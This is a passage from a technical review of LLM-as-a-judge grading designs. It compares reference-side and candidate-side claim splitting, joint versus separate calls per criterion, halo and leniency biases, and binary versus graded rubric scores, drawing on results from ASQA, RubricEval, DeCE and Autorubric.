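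| Bidirectional | 0.9800 (431) | 0.9000 (852) | 0.9825 (1,258) |

The large differences are on ASQA, and they come almost entirely from the incomplete answers. These are the shares of incomplete ASQA answers that each judge correctly labelled "partially supported":

| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Overall | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
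| Reference-side | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |
| Bidirectional | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |

One question asked when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gave 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the candidate gave only the 1923 date. The candidate-side judge confirmed that date and labelled the answer "supported", while the overall and reference-side judges detected the omission. GPT-4.1 made this mistake so often that its candidate-side accuracy on ASQA was 0.565, compared with the 0.5 it would have scored by answering "supported" every time.

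Splitting the reference was worth the extra tokens on ASQA, where it used 28–29% more than the overall judgement and was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate. On QAMPARI it used 63–69% more tokens and improved accuracy very little, because the overall judge was already right more than 99% of the time. A judge presumably doesn't need a checklist to recognise that half of a plain list is incomplete.

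On ASQA, bidirectional splitting did worse than reference-side splitting with all three judges and cost more. Zhang does not identify the reason. The list of candidate claims may make the judge more likely to answer "supported", since the reference supports all of them in these rows.

The reference-side judge may benefit mostly from the instruction to look for omissions rather than from the written lists, which come after the label. In 69% of reference-side replies, the structured record was the entire output, so unless these judges did some hidden reasoning, they chose a label before writing down any claims.

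### Copies and halves

Zhang's test answers favour the reference-side judge. Every partial answer lacks about half of the listed answers, and that judge checks for missing content. The supported answers are verbatim copies, so every design labelled at least 94% of them correctly. No judge had to recognise a complete answer in different words, so being too strict with paraphrases would not have lowered a judge's score.

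The main weakness of reference-side splitting also went untested. The prompt doesn't ask about claims outside the reference, so a judge that follows it literally would overlook a falsehood added to an answer that covers the whole reference. None of the three collections included such an answer.

The prompts also gave the judges unequal guidance. None of the four defines the labels or explains that an omission makes an answer only partially supported. The overall prompt mentions completeness and the reference-side prompt mentions coverage, but the candidate-side prompt mentions neither. A judge that labelled a correct but incomplete answer "supported" was arguably following its prompt.

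### Changes to wording, length and format

To test whether the prompt's wording caused the gap, Zhang wrote two more versions of the candidate-side and overall prompts and ran them on 50 ASQA rows. Opus 4.6 scored 0.78 with all three candidate-side versions and between 0.88 and 0.94 with the overall ones. One of the new candidate-side prompts told the judge to focus on "factual accuracy and completeness", but that was not enough to make the judge look for omissions.

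Limiting output length made little difference either. With caps of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, Opus 4.6 stayed at 0.76 with the candidate-side prompt and at 0.86 to 0.88 with the overall prompt.

The test of output format is more revealing. Zhang gave the judge the overall prompt, including the instruction not to split the answer, but had it fill in the candidate-side fields, such as "supported claims" and "unsupported claims". If splitting caused the gap, accuracy should have returned to the overall judge's level. It mostly didn't:

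| Prompt and fields (50 ASQA rows) | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall prompt, its own fields | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Overall prompt, candidate-side fields | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Candidate-side prompt and fields | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Zhang concludes that matching the fields does not close the gap. The fields also seem to have caused most of it, since changing them led to drops of 8 and 10 points, while the instruction to split led to further drops of only 2 and 4. One row is worth 2 points here, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the overall judge's fields include one for "unsupported or missing points", and adding a field like that may be an easy way to make a judge look for missing points.

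*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) uses a similar prompt in a candidate-side method for grading legal answers. The judge splits the candidate into points and labels each one. In the same call, it adds any point the answer should have contained and marks it as missing, so precision and recall can both be computed from one list. The reference is optional, but without it, finding omissions depends on the judge's legal knowledge.

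### False answers instead of incomplete ones

The order reversed on TruthfulQA, where splitting the candidate's claims was at least as accurate as the overall judgement for every judge. The advantage was clearest for Gemini Flash Lite (0.9625 against 0.9300) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.9750 against 0.9450). For Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the advantage depended on only four questions each, too few to rule out chance.

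One question was which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer was that you have to drive on the right. The overall judge labeled this partially supported, while the candidate-side and reference-side judges labeled it unsupported. "Partially supported" is never the correct label in this collection, so a judge that chooses it is always marked wrong.

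Zhang hypothesizes that checking one claim at a time helps a judge notice contradictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because splitting the reference instead did about as well on the same questions. When the reference is one short claim, an answer that contradicts it also fails to cover it, so both kinds of splitting give the same verdict.

### Whether an omission is an error

In the version of the Thirteenth Amendment question Zhang used, the user asks only when the states ratified it. The reference also gives the date Congress passed it and the number of states that had ratified by the end of February 1865. A candidate that gives only 6 December 1865 fully answers the question, but the mechanical procedure labelled it "partially supported". A QAMPARI question asks for "something that Saipa manufactured", and a candidate that named two correct car models got the same label because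 the reference lists five.

Zhang relabelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each collection, according to whether the answer was factually correct. Nine labels changed. All nine were ASQA answers that went from "partially supported" to "supported", including the one on the Thirteenth Amendment. These nine changes were enough to reverse the ranking of the designs:

| Rows correct out of 60 (original / new labels) | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
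|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 53 / 54 | 49 / 54 | 48 / 55 |
| Overall | 55 / 52 | 50 / 53 | 50 / 53 |
| Reference-side | 59 / 50 | 56 / 51 | 55 / 52 |

With Opus 4.6, the reference-side judge had called all nine answers partially supported, so all nine verdicts were counted as wrong under the new labels. The candidate-side judge now ranked first with every model, but it beat the overall judge by only one or two rows. One person assigned the new labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts, so the exercise can't establish which design people would agree with more, but it does show that the ranking depends on whether the label treats an omission as an error.

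An attempt to use more natural answers was inconclusive. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang labelled the 100 full answers "supported" and shortened versions of them "partially supported". The procedure failed to shorten 25 of the answers, and nobody checked whether the full ones were complete. The reference-side judges accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers. The judges may have been too strict, or the answers may have omitted parts of the reference.

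### Required and merely helpful content

One remedy is to mark which parts of the reference an answer must include. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) does this for legal questions with a method called DeCE. Legal editors wrote a reference answer to each of 224 questions and divided it into required information, such as the statute that settles the matter, and helpful information, such as further cases that support the same point.

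DeCE then scores precision and recall separately. For recall, a language model turns the required information into yes-or-no criteria, and the judge decides whether the candidate meets each one. For precision, the model lists the candidate's claims, and the judge decides whether the full reference, including the helpful part, supports each one. An answer is therefore not penalized for leaving out a helpful case, but citing one counts toward its precision. In an example about medical malpractice in Minnesota, the candidate met three of four criteria, for a recall of 0.75, and the reference supported four of the candidate's six claims, for a precision of 0.67.

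*Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) also has a language model turn a reference answer into scoring points, but lets the points differ in importance. The model writes many short points when the reference is dense with information and fewer, longer ones when it is not.

Marking required content fixes only the recall score. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate can lose precision for citing a valid case that the reference doesn't list. This may happen often. Half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had a precision of about 0.42 or less, yet when the same judge scored each answer overall from 0 to 4, it rated 71.3% of the model's answers "excellent", a grade reserved for fully correct and comprehensive answers. The judge may have overlooked errors in its overall scoring, but many of the "unsupported" claims were probably true but missing from the reference.

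### Agreement with lawyers

To validate DeCE, Yu and colleagues had four experienced US lawyers score 100 answers (five models' answers to each of 20 questions) for precision and recall. They then calculated how closely each automatic score correlated with the lawyers' scores. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is none. Every method in the table used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the reference answers.

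| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPTScore (scores precision and recall without splitting) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker (splits both texts, all claims equal) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| One overall score from 0 to 4 | – | – | 0.35 |

Splitting the candidate answer did not improve agreement with the lawyers on precision, since GPTScore matched DeCE without splitting. DeCE's advantage was in recall, which fits the ASQA results. But RAGChecker also splits the reference, and its recall scores agreed with the lawyers' much less than GPTScore's did. Splitting the reference was apparently not enough without criteria that identify what the question requires.

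The gap between 0.78 and 0.35 exaggerates DeCE's advantage over an overall score, because the lawyers' F2 combines precision and recall the same way DeCE does. Lawyers also gave overall scores to GPT-4o's answers to all 224 questions. The overall judge's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with these, and DeCE's had 0.46. The two comparisons used different sets of answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but each method agreed better with lawyers who graded in its own format.

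Two further choices may have raised DeCE's agreement with the lawyers. The researchers say the lawyers assessed recall by checking whether answers satisfied criteria, which is also how DeCE calculates it. They chose F2 over other ways of combining precision and recall partly because DeCE's recall agreed with the lawyers better than its precision did. Only one lawyer assessed each answer, so we don't know how closely two lawyers would have agreed.

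### Correcting the generated criteria

Experts reviewed all 979 criteria that the language model had drawn from the 224 reference answers. They changed 117 of them (11.95%), rejected 7 and added 20. Yu and colleagues conclude that experts need only check the model's criteria lightly.

The share of affected questions is much larger. Experts accepted the whole list unchanged for 54.5% of the questions and made at least one correction for the rest. With about four criteria per question, one bad criterion can shift a recall score by a quarter. The experts also worked from the model's drafts, and a badly worded criterion is easier to spot in a draft than a missing one.

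Some corrections made a vague criterion more specific or separated a statute from the cases that interpret it. Others loosened a criterion that had copied the reference too closely. One criterion had required the answer to cite either of two named Massachusetts cases, and the experts changed it to also accept any other relevant case that establishes the same principles of municipal liability. The original criterion would have failed a correct answer that cited a different case, just as a criterion copied from an induction proof fails a correct proof by factoring.

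### The judge in the Thomson report

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of language models from Thomson Reuters, uses DeCE to grade legal question answering. It repeats the correlation of 0.78 and the correction rate of 11.95% from the 2025 study, with which it shares several authors, so these figures are not independent confirmation.

The report also suggests that fields without a clear hierarchy of sources can grade content as "must-have", "should-have" or "nice-to-have" instead of dividing it into two categories. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many automatically generated criteria needed correction.

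The Thomson judges score the factuality and completeness of long research reports by different standards. Factuality is a form of precision. The judge splits the report into claims and checks them against the sources the report cites, so a true claim doesn't count as unsupported just because a reference answer omits it. Completeness is a form of recall, which the judge measures with a list of criteria for the question. One example is a report about defamation in New York. When scoring factuality, the judge confirmed two claims in a sentence about statements of opinion. When scoring completeness, it checked whether the report explained when an opinion is still grounds for a lawsuit.

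The two scores can differ widely. On journalism tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 for factuality and 0.37 for completeness, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.66 and 0.65. GPT-5.4's reports were mostly accurate but left out a great deal, and Sonnet 5's covered more with weaker support. A plain average would hide this difference, because both models would get about 0.65.

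## Whether judging one criterion at a time lightens the judge's task

People who recommend separate calls over a joint call often say that judging one criterion at a time lightens the judge's task. This idea comes from research on human thinking.

### Cognitive load in people and in models

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. John Sweller, the psychologist who developed cognitive load theory, traces much of this demand to element interactivity, the extent to which a person has to process pieces of information together because each makes sense only in relation to the others. Memorising twenty foreign words takes a while but has low interactivity, because a student can learn each word alone, while putting the words of a foreign sentence in the right order has high interactivity. Donald Campbell's 1988 review of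 task complexity adds other sources of difficulty, including the number of paths a person must consider at once. Huynh and colleagues apply both ideas to judges, defining a grading prompt as more complex when it contains more criteria, when its descriptions of score levels depend more on one another, and when the judge has more ambiguity to resolve.

On Sweller's account, a checklist of unrelated criteria is long but not especially demanding. A marker can check the Senate date in the Thirteenth Amendment answer, forget it and move on to the House date. Giving the answer one overall score involves higher interactivity, because the marker has to weigh the missing vote against the false claim about 36 states. The theory therefore gives more support to replacing an overall judgement with separate criteria than to judging each criterion in its own call.

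A language model can draw on the whole prompt each time it produces a word, so a criterion doesn't fade while the model processes the answer, as it might in a person's working memory. Judging several criteria together could still be harder, for two reasons. The model has to pick out the sentences relevant to each criterion, and other criteria with similar wording could make it pick out the wrong ones. It also does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so a check that needs more has to happen in written reasoning, and the model may write less reasoning for each criterion when it judges them all at once.

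The case for separate calls then rests on three premises:

1. In a joint call, the judge has to keep track of many requirements while assessing one answer.
2. Keeping track of many requirements causes the judge to miss some of them and to confuse the evidence for one with the evidence for another.
3. A separate call contains only one requirement, which removes both problems.

The disagreement is mostly about premise 2, which could be true of one model and false of another. Separate calls could also be more accurate for reasons unrelated to load, and each reason predicts different errors.

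| Explanation | Errors to expect in a joint call | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Missed requirements and confused evidence, especially on long lists | Shorter lists or a stronger judge |
| Less computation per verdict | Careless verdicts of every kind | More reasoning on each criterion |
| Halo effect | Verdicts on the same answer that are too alike | Keeping each verdict out of the prompt for the others |
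| Drift towards "yes" | Unmet requirements marked as met, in good and bad answers alike | Correcting for the judge's leniency |

### The RubricEval results

Pan, Lin and colleagues state the load explanation most clearly in *RUBRICEVAL*, a benchmark published in March 2026. For each item, a judge decides whether an answer meets one requirement of the user's instructions. The researchers ran two judges on a sample of the items in both modes, with and without a written rationale before the verdict. The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy.

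| Mode | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint call, no reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Joint call, reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Separate calls, no reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| Separate calls, reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

When the judge could reason, separate calls for each criterion scored higher than one joint call, by 7.5 points for Qwen and 11.7 for GPT-4.1. Without reasoning, the gaps were almost the same, at 8.0 and 12.1 points. If the joint call did worse only because the judge could not reason enough, allowing reasoning should have narrowed the gaps more. However, a judge that writes one rationale for the whole list may still write little about each criterion.

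Pan and colleagues call greater cognitive load a "likely explanation" for the gap, but this is a conjecture, because comparing the two modes can't distinguish load from the other explanations.

The size of the gap also depends partly on how the researchers built the benchmark. They started with 20,685 criteria and had four models each judge all the criteria in each list in a single call. They discarded every criterion on which the four models agreed. The same models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time and gave their reasons. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the correct label, and the item went into the Easy set (2,034 items). Where they still disagreed, two reasoning models read the reasons, and if those two agreed, their verdict became the label and the item went into the Hard set (1,452 items).

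This procedure puts joint calls at a disadvantage. Every item that was kept had at least one yes and one no among the four models' joint verdicts, so at most three of the four could match the label, and the models' average accuracy in that joint call couldn't exceed 75%. On the Easy items, the same models were always right when they judged criteria separately, because the label was the verdict they all gave.

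GPT-4.1 was one of the four models used for the labelling. With reasoning, it scored 95.7% on the Easy set with separate calls and 79.8% with joint calls, a gap close to what the selection alone would produce. Qwen2.5-32B also did better with separate calls on that set (88.0% against 77.2%), and its result is better evidence because it took no part in the labelling. But if different models tend to fail on the same items, the selection put joint calls at a disadvantage for Qwen too.

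The Hard set is a fairer test, because the four models had disagreed about these items in both modes. With reasoning, separate calls were more accurate by 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.2 for GPT-4.1. But on Hard items about system prompts, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role, joint calls with reasoning were more accurate, by 6.1 points for Qwen and 4.2 for GPT-4.1, although Pan and colleagues say the advantage of separate calls holds across all types of instruction.

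Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of 160 labels, so the labels are reasonable but not accurate enough to settle differences of a few points. This is particularly true on the Hard set, where the labels are based on rationales that models wrote while judging criteria separately. The benchmark also keeps only 17% of the original criteria. The gain from separate calls would be smaller on an ordinary list, which contains many requirements that are easy to judge either separately or together.

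Pan and colleagues also measured how far judges differ from one another. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 graded one model's answers on CFBench, a Chinese test of instruction following. When they judged all the requirements in one call without reasoning, the share they marked as met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate calls and reasoning, it ranged from 62% to 74%, so the spread fell from 25 points to 12. The scores therefore depended less on the choice of judge, though they were not necessarily more valid. Because the second condition added reasoning as well as separate calls, some of the improvement may come from the reasoning.

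### Instruction following and essays

In a May 2026 paper, Huynh and colleagues compared the modes using human labels. Their instruction-following test has 250 answers, five for each of 50 instructions. Three experts gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and a yes or no on each requirement.

The two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, did the same. The researchers calculated scores from the probability that a judge assigned to each possible verdict, so a criterion scored 0.7 if the judge gave "yes" a probability of 0.7. They then calculated Kendall's tau between these scores and the experts'.

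| Judge | Separate calls | Joint call | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.167 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.445 | 0.166 | 0.470 |

Judges agreed with the experts far more in separate calls than in joint calls, and no judge had helped to select the items. The last column measures agreement with the experts' overall scores, while the other two measure agreement with their yes-or-no verdicts, so the columns do not show that an overall score is best.

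The two kinds of label even put different limits on tau. Suppose that a share $p$ of the human labels are yes, the rest are no, and no two of the judge's scores tie. The version of tau that adjusts for ties then has a maximum of

$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{2p(1-p)}.$$

Even a judge that ranks every met requirement above every unmet one would reach only 0.71 if half the labels are yes, and 0.57 if 80% are. If the labels were instead five equally common score levels, a judge could reach 0.89. GPT-4o's 0.464 on yes-or-no labels could therefore be closer to the maximum possible than its 0.536 on scores.

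In joint calls, the judges' probabilities were heavily skewed towards "yes". With separate calls, the distribution was closer to the experts'. The joint scores must also have ranked met and unmet requirements less accurately, because tau fell, and tau depends only on how the scores rank, so a uniform lean towards "yes" wouldn't lower it. One possible reason is that a model that has just written several yeses becomes likely to write another regardless of the next criterion. The ranking would then depend on tiny differences between probabilities close to 1. The heavier load of a joint call could also explain the poorer ranking, but it doesn't explain why the errors favoured "yes".

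Huynh and colleagues attribute the advantage of separate calls to less confirmation bias, the tendency to stick to an early judgement. A marker who decides at the start that an essay is weak may then give it low marks on every criterion.

The difference was much smaller in their essay results. Both judges scored American school essays on three topics, with four or five criteria per topic, giving 13 comparisons between separate and joint calls for each judge, or 26 in all. Scores from separate calls agreed significantly better with human scores in 17 comparisons. Scores from joint calls did so in four, all with GPT-4o as the judge. The largest gap in tau was 0.057, compared with about 0.3 on instruction following.

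The order of the criteria may matter, but the evidence is mixed. On both topics that asked students to write about a source text, GPT-4o judged "content", the first criterion, better in a joint call and "language", the third, better in separate calls. Interference from earlier verdicts would explain this. On the remaining topic, however, it judged "ideas", at the start of the list, better in separate calls and "conventions", at the end, better in a joint call. "Language" also had the lowest tau in both modes, so the criterion itself is probably part of the problem.

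Graded examples helped GPT-4o more than separate calls did. For "word choice", its tau was 0.439 in a joint call and 0.452 with separate calls. It rose to 0.554 when each separate call also included more context and three scored essays. On instruction following, where the examples came from unrelated instructions, the same kind of change raised tau only from 0.464 to 0.471. Llama's agreement on "word choice" fell from 0.547 to 0.507 when it received the examples.

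### The halo effect

Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) presents a direct test for it in language models. A model rates one attribute of something, first with no other information and then after reading praise or criticism of an unrelated attribute. If the rating moves in the same direction as the praise or criticism, the model shows the halo effect.

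Most studies of judges can't use this test, because the qualities of a real text are related. A well-organised essay is often well argued too, so similar scores for organisation and argument may be correct.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores. The experts rated nearly all the summaries as highly consistent, which limits how strongly their two scores could correlate, but this probably can't account for such a large gap. The researchers also varied the position of coherence in the list. GPT-3.5's rank correlation (tau) with the experts was 0.400 when it scored coherence first and 0.368 when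 it scored it last, a much smaller difference than the 0.979 correlation might suggest.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested separate calls as a remedy. Twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination on five competencies. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that accounts for essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty. If the remaining errors on one competency correlate with those on the others, the scores reflect a shared impression that the model doesn't explain. Scoring each competency in a separate call halved this correlation. The judges in the main runs could write only 100 tokens per reply, which left them little room to reason, so the effect may be smaller in judges that reason at length.

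Trained human markers also show this halo effect. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the judges' halo was at or above the human range, but the judges and the humans had used different scoring schemes. When both used the same scheme, no judge showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters.

If a study treats human scores as correct and those scores contain a halo effect, a judge with a similar halo effect may agree with them more closely than one that assesses each criterion independently. Separate calls to the judge could then make its verdicts more valid while lowering their measured agreement with people.

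### Nine collections with human labels

In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested both modes on nine collections of human-labelled answers, with 1,021 texts and 5,003 verdicts in total. Their Autorubric framework uses separate calls by default. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all relatively cheap models that reason before they answer. The criteria had the same wording in both modes.

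The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge gained or lost in a joint call compared with separate calls. HealthBench and RiceChem have only yes-or-no criteria, and the others mostly have ordered levels.

| Collection | Criteria per text | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 3 | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
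| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 4 | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| USR-TC (dialogue replies) | 5 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| USR-PC (dialogue replies) | 5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 6 | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 6.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| FED-Turn (single dialogue turns) | 8 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 10 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |

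Joint calls were more accurate in 13 of the 27 comparisons, separate calls in 11, and three were tied. Only Luna's and Gemini's gains from joint calls on ELLIPSE stayed significant under the main test after correction for the number of comparisons. Over all nine collections, joint calls were ahead by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Without ELLIPSE, separate calls were ahead by 0.5 points for Luna and 0.7 for Gemini, and joint calls by 1.2 for DeepSeek, all compatible with zero. On the two yes-or-no collections, which most resemble the tests by Pan and Huynh, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points for any judge.

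The gains on ELLIPSE don't show that judges understood the essays better in a joint call. Both judges had been too harsh. Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human ones with separate calls and 1.05 below in a joint call, so a general rise in its scores made more of them match the human ones. Luna's accuracy on "cohesion" fell from 44.6% to 32.6%, while its accuracy on "syntax", "vocabulary" and "phraseology" rose by 11 to 18 points. A halo effect could also produce this pattern by pulling the scores for different traits closer together. DeepSeek became slightly harsher in a joint call, so joint calls don't always raise scores.

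Luna still gave different verdicts in the two modes on 24.3% of criteria, Gemini on 11.6% and DeepSeek on 22.6%. Some of these differences were random, since sending the same joint request twice changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts in a sample. The rest appear to come from the mode, but the changes made verdicts wrong about as often as they corrected them.

The joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, and the providers could have updated the models in between. Updates could explain these results only if they happened to cancel out a real advantage for separate calls in three unrelated models.

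### Judges that reason before answering

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the judges that did much worse in joint calls in Huynh's study, don't reason before answering unless prompted to. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges reason by default, which might explain why the gap disappeared in their study.

The best evidence that reasoning improves judges comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters:

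| Set-up | Average accuracy | Accuracy on safety | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 84.2% | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 80.0% | 84.5% | 3.0 |
| Rubric added | 84.0% | 95.3% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer added | 85.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 87.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning gained 10.5 points for less than twice the computation, while combining several verdicts tripled the computation and gained less than one point. If separate calls help by adding computation, the judge presumably has to use it to reason about the criterion, not just answer again. Reasoning also made verdicts steadier when the researchers lengthened the worse answer or added irrelevant remarks.

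On safety, however, a rubric improved accuracy more than reasoning did, probably because the judge needed to know what counts as a proper refusal. A judge can't reliably infer a policy that the prompt leaves out. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, remained below 50% accuracy on safety and on the hardest chat comparisons.

Jayarao and colleagues asked for one verdict per pair of answers and didn't compare joint with separate calls. RubricEval did compare them, and reasoning raised accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points with either kind of call, leaving the advantage of separate calls almost unchanged. This is evidence that reasoning doesn't fully substitute for separate calls, although the selection of items exaggerated their advantage both with and without reasoning.

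Extra reasoning barely changes the accuracy of judges that already reason. Rao and Callison-Burch reran the separate calls at high reasoning effort, where Luna used 1.8 times as many reasoning tokens as before and Gemini 3.0 times as many. Accuracy over all nine collections changed by at most half a point for any judge. The only clear gain was Gemini's 2.5 points on ELLIPSE. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test joint calls at high effort, or separate or joint calls without reasoning, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning made the two modes equally accurate.

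### The cost of separate calls

Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, but the bill rises much less. These are Rao and Callison-Burch's totals for the nine collections:

| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, separate and joint | 5,003 and 1,021 | 5,003 and 1,021 | 5,003 and 1,021 |
| Cost of separate calls | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost of joint calls | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
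| Cost ratio | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| Reasoning tokens in joint calls, as a share of those in separate calls | 50% | 66% | 66% |

Most of the cost comes from the text that judges write, and they write something about every criterion in both modes. But they reason less per criterion in a joint call, as the last row shows. Luna used half as much reasoning in joint calls without becoming less accurate overall.

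DeepSeek's ratio is low partly because its requests went through different suppliers on the two dates. At list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56. The ratio also depends on the number of criteria in the rubric. For Gemini, it was 1.33 on HealthBench, which had two criteria per text, and 2.47 on the dialogues, which had ten.

Prompt caching narrows the cost difference between separate and joint calls for some judges. Providers charge less for opening text that many requests share, such as the instructions to the judge. Without this discount, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as its joint ones. The discount hardly ever covered the candidate answer, because each request gave the criterion first. Putting the answer first should make separate calls cheaper for long texts, but the judge would then process the answer before the criterion, which might affect its accuracy.

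A failed joint request loses every verdict for that answer. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed joint requests, but only nine to nine failed separate requests.

### Longer lists and stronger judges

If load causes the errors in joint calls, longer lists of criteria should produce more errors, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results don't show this. Of the losses that were significant in the uncorrected test, the two largest were on collections with three and four criteria. On the collection with ten criteria, the direction of the result varied by judge, though that collection has only 25 dialogues, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

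In RubricEval, too, the number of criteria doesn't predict how much separate calls improve accuracy. Three quarters of its system-prompt items come from the source with the longest lists, almost ten criteria per instruction. With reasoning, separate calls improved accuracy on system-prompt items by only 0.4 points for Qwen and 1.8 for GPT-4.1, but by 15.9 and 25.6 points on conversations with several turns, whose lists are shorter. The comparison used a sample of the benchmark, so its lists may have differed somewhat in length from those in the full set.

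Load might instead depend on how much text the judge must search, or appear only with lists longer than these. In *Curse of Knowledge*, some judges never reported more than about 15 flaws in a joint assessment, which suggests that some limit exists. Research reports can have about that many criteria. The benchmark in Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric paper averages 14.3 per question, but the judges there graded them only in separate calls.

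For lists of ordinary length, blaming "load" mostly just restates that some judges do worse in joint calls. The results for GPT-4o and Llama on instruction following are better described as a drift towards "yes", and Sunkavalli's experiment directly supports the halo effect. Both can happen without the judge running out of capacity.

The benefit of separate calls probably shrinks with stronger judges. It was very large for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on instruction following, a few points for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 on the fairer half of RubricEval, and absent on average for three models from 2026. These studies also used different tasks and labels, so judge strength isn't the only possible reason. GPT-4o showed a much smaller gap on essays than on instruction following, so the task alone can make a large difference. No study here ran old and new judges on the same items in both modes.

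A designer with a recent reasoning model can reasonably start with joint calls and use the savings to have people label a few hundred verdicts. Running both joint and separate calls on that sample would show whether separate calls are worth paying for. The designer should also repeat the joint run, because up to a seventh of the verdicts may change between runs of the same prompt. Separate calls are the safer default with a judge that is older, very small, or answers without reasoning.

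## Yes-or-no verdicts compared with graded scores

Advice to grade with yes-or-no criteria usually recommends both asking more questions and allowing fewer possible answers to each, but a designer can do either without the other. UniEval, a method from *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), uses a single yes-or-no question for each quality, such as whether a summary is coherent. *HelloBench* (2024), a test of long-form writing, uses a list of yes-or-no questions, but the judge scores each one on five levels from 0 to 1.

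### How yeses and noes add up to a scale

If a rubric has $n$ equally weighted criteria, each with $L$ evenly spaced levels, the total can take $n(L-1)+1$ values.

| | Two levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 2 possible totals | 5 |
| Ten criteria | 11 | 41 |

Ten yes-or-no criteria allow eleven totals, more than twice as many as a single score from 1 to 5. These totals form a finer scale only if the criteria differ from one another. Ten rewordings of "gives the date of ratification" would put nearly every answer at 0 or 10. The scale is also lost if any competent answer meets all ten criteria, since nearly every answer would then score 10.

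Yes-or-no criteria form a scale if they differ in difficulty. Suppose three criteria require an answer about the Thirteenth Amendment to give the right decade, year and day of ratification, respectively. An answer of "1865" meets two of them, and "6 December 1865" meets all three. Together they amount to one criterion with four levels. Any graded criterion can be rewritten as yes-or-no criteria this way, provided someone can say where each level begins.

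Criteria that differ in content produce another kind of scale. The three criteria about the Senate, the House and ratification are about equally hard, and their total is the number of facts the answer covers.

A spread of totals can also come from noise. An undecided judge might say yes to six rewordings of the same question and no to four. The resulting total of 6 reflects the judge's inconsistency, even though it looks like a fine distinction.

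### Two and three levels in ResearchRubrics

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known figures in favour of binary verdicts. It is a benchmark for "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports, and it has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Nine annotators assessed 303 reports from three commercial systems. Three judges, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed the same reports and marked each criterion "satisfied" (1), "partially satisfied" (0.5) or "not satisfied" (0).

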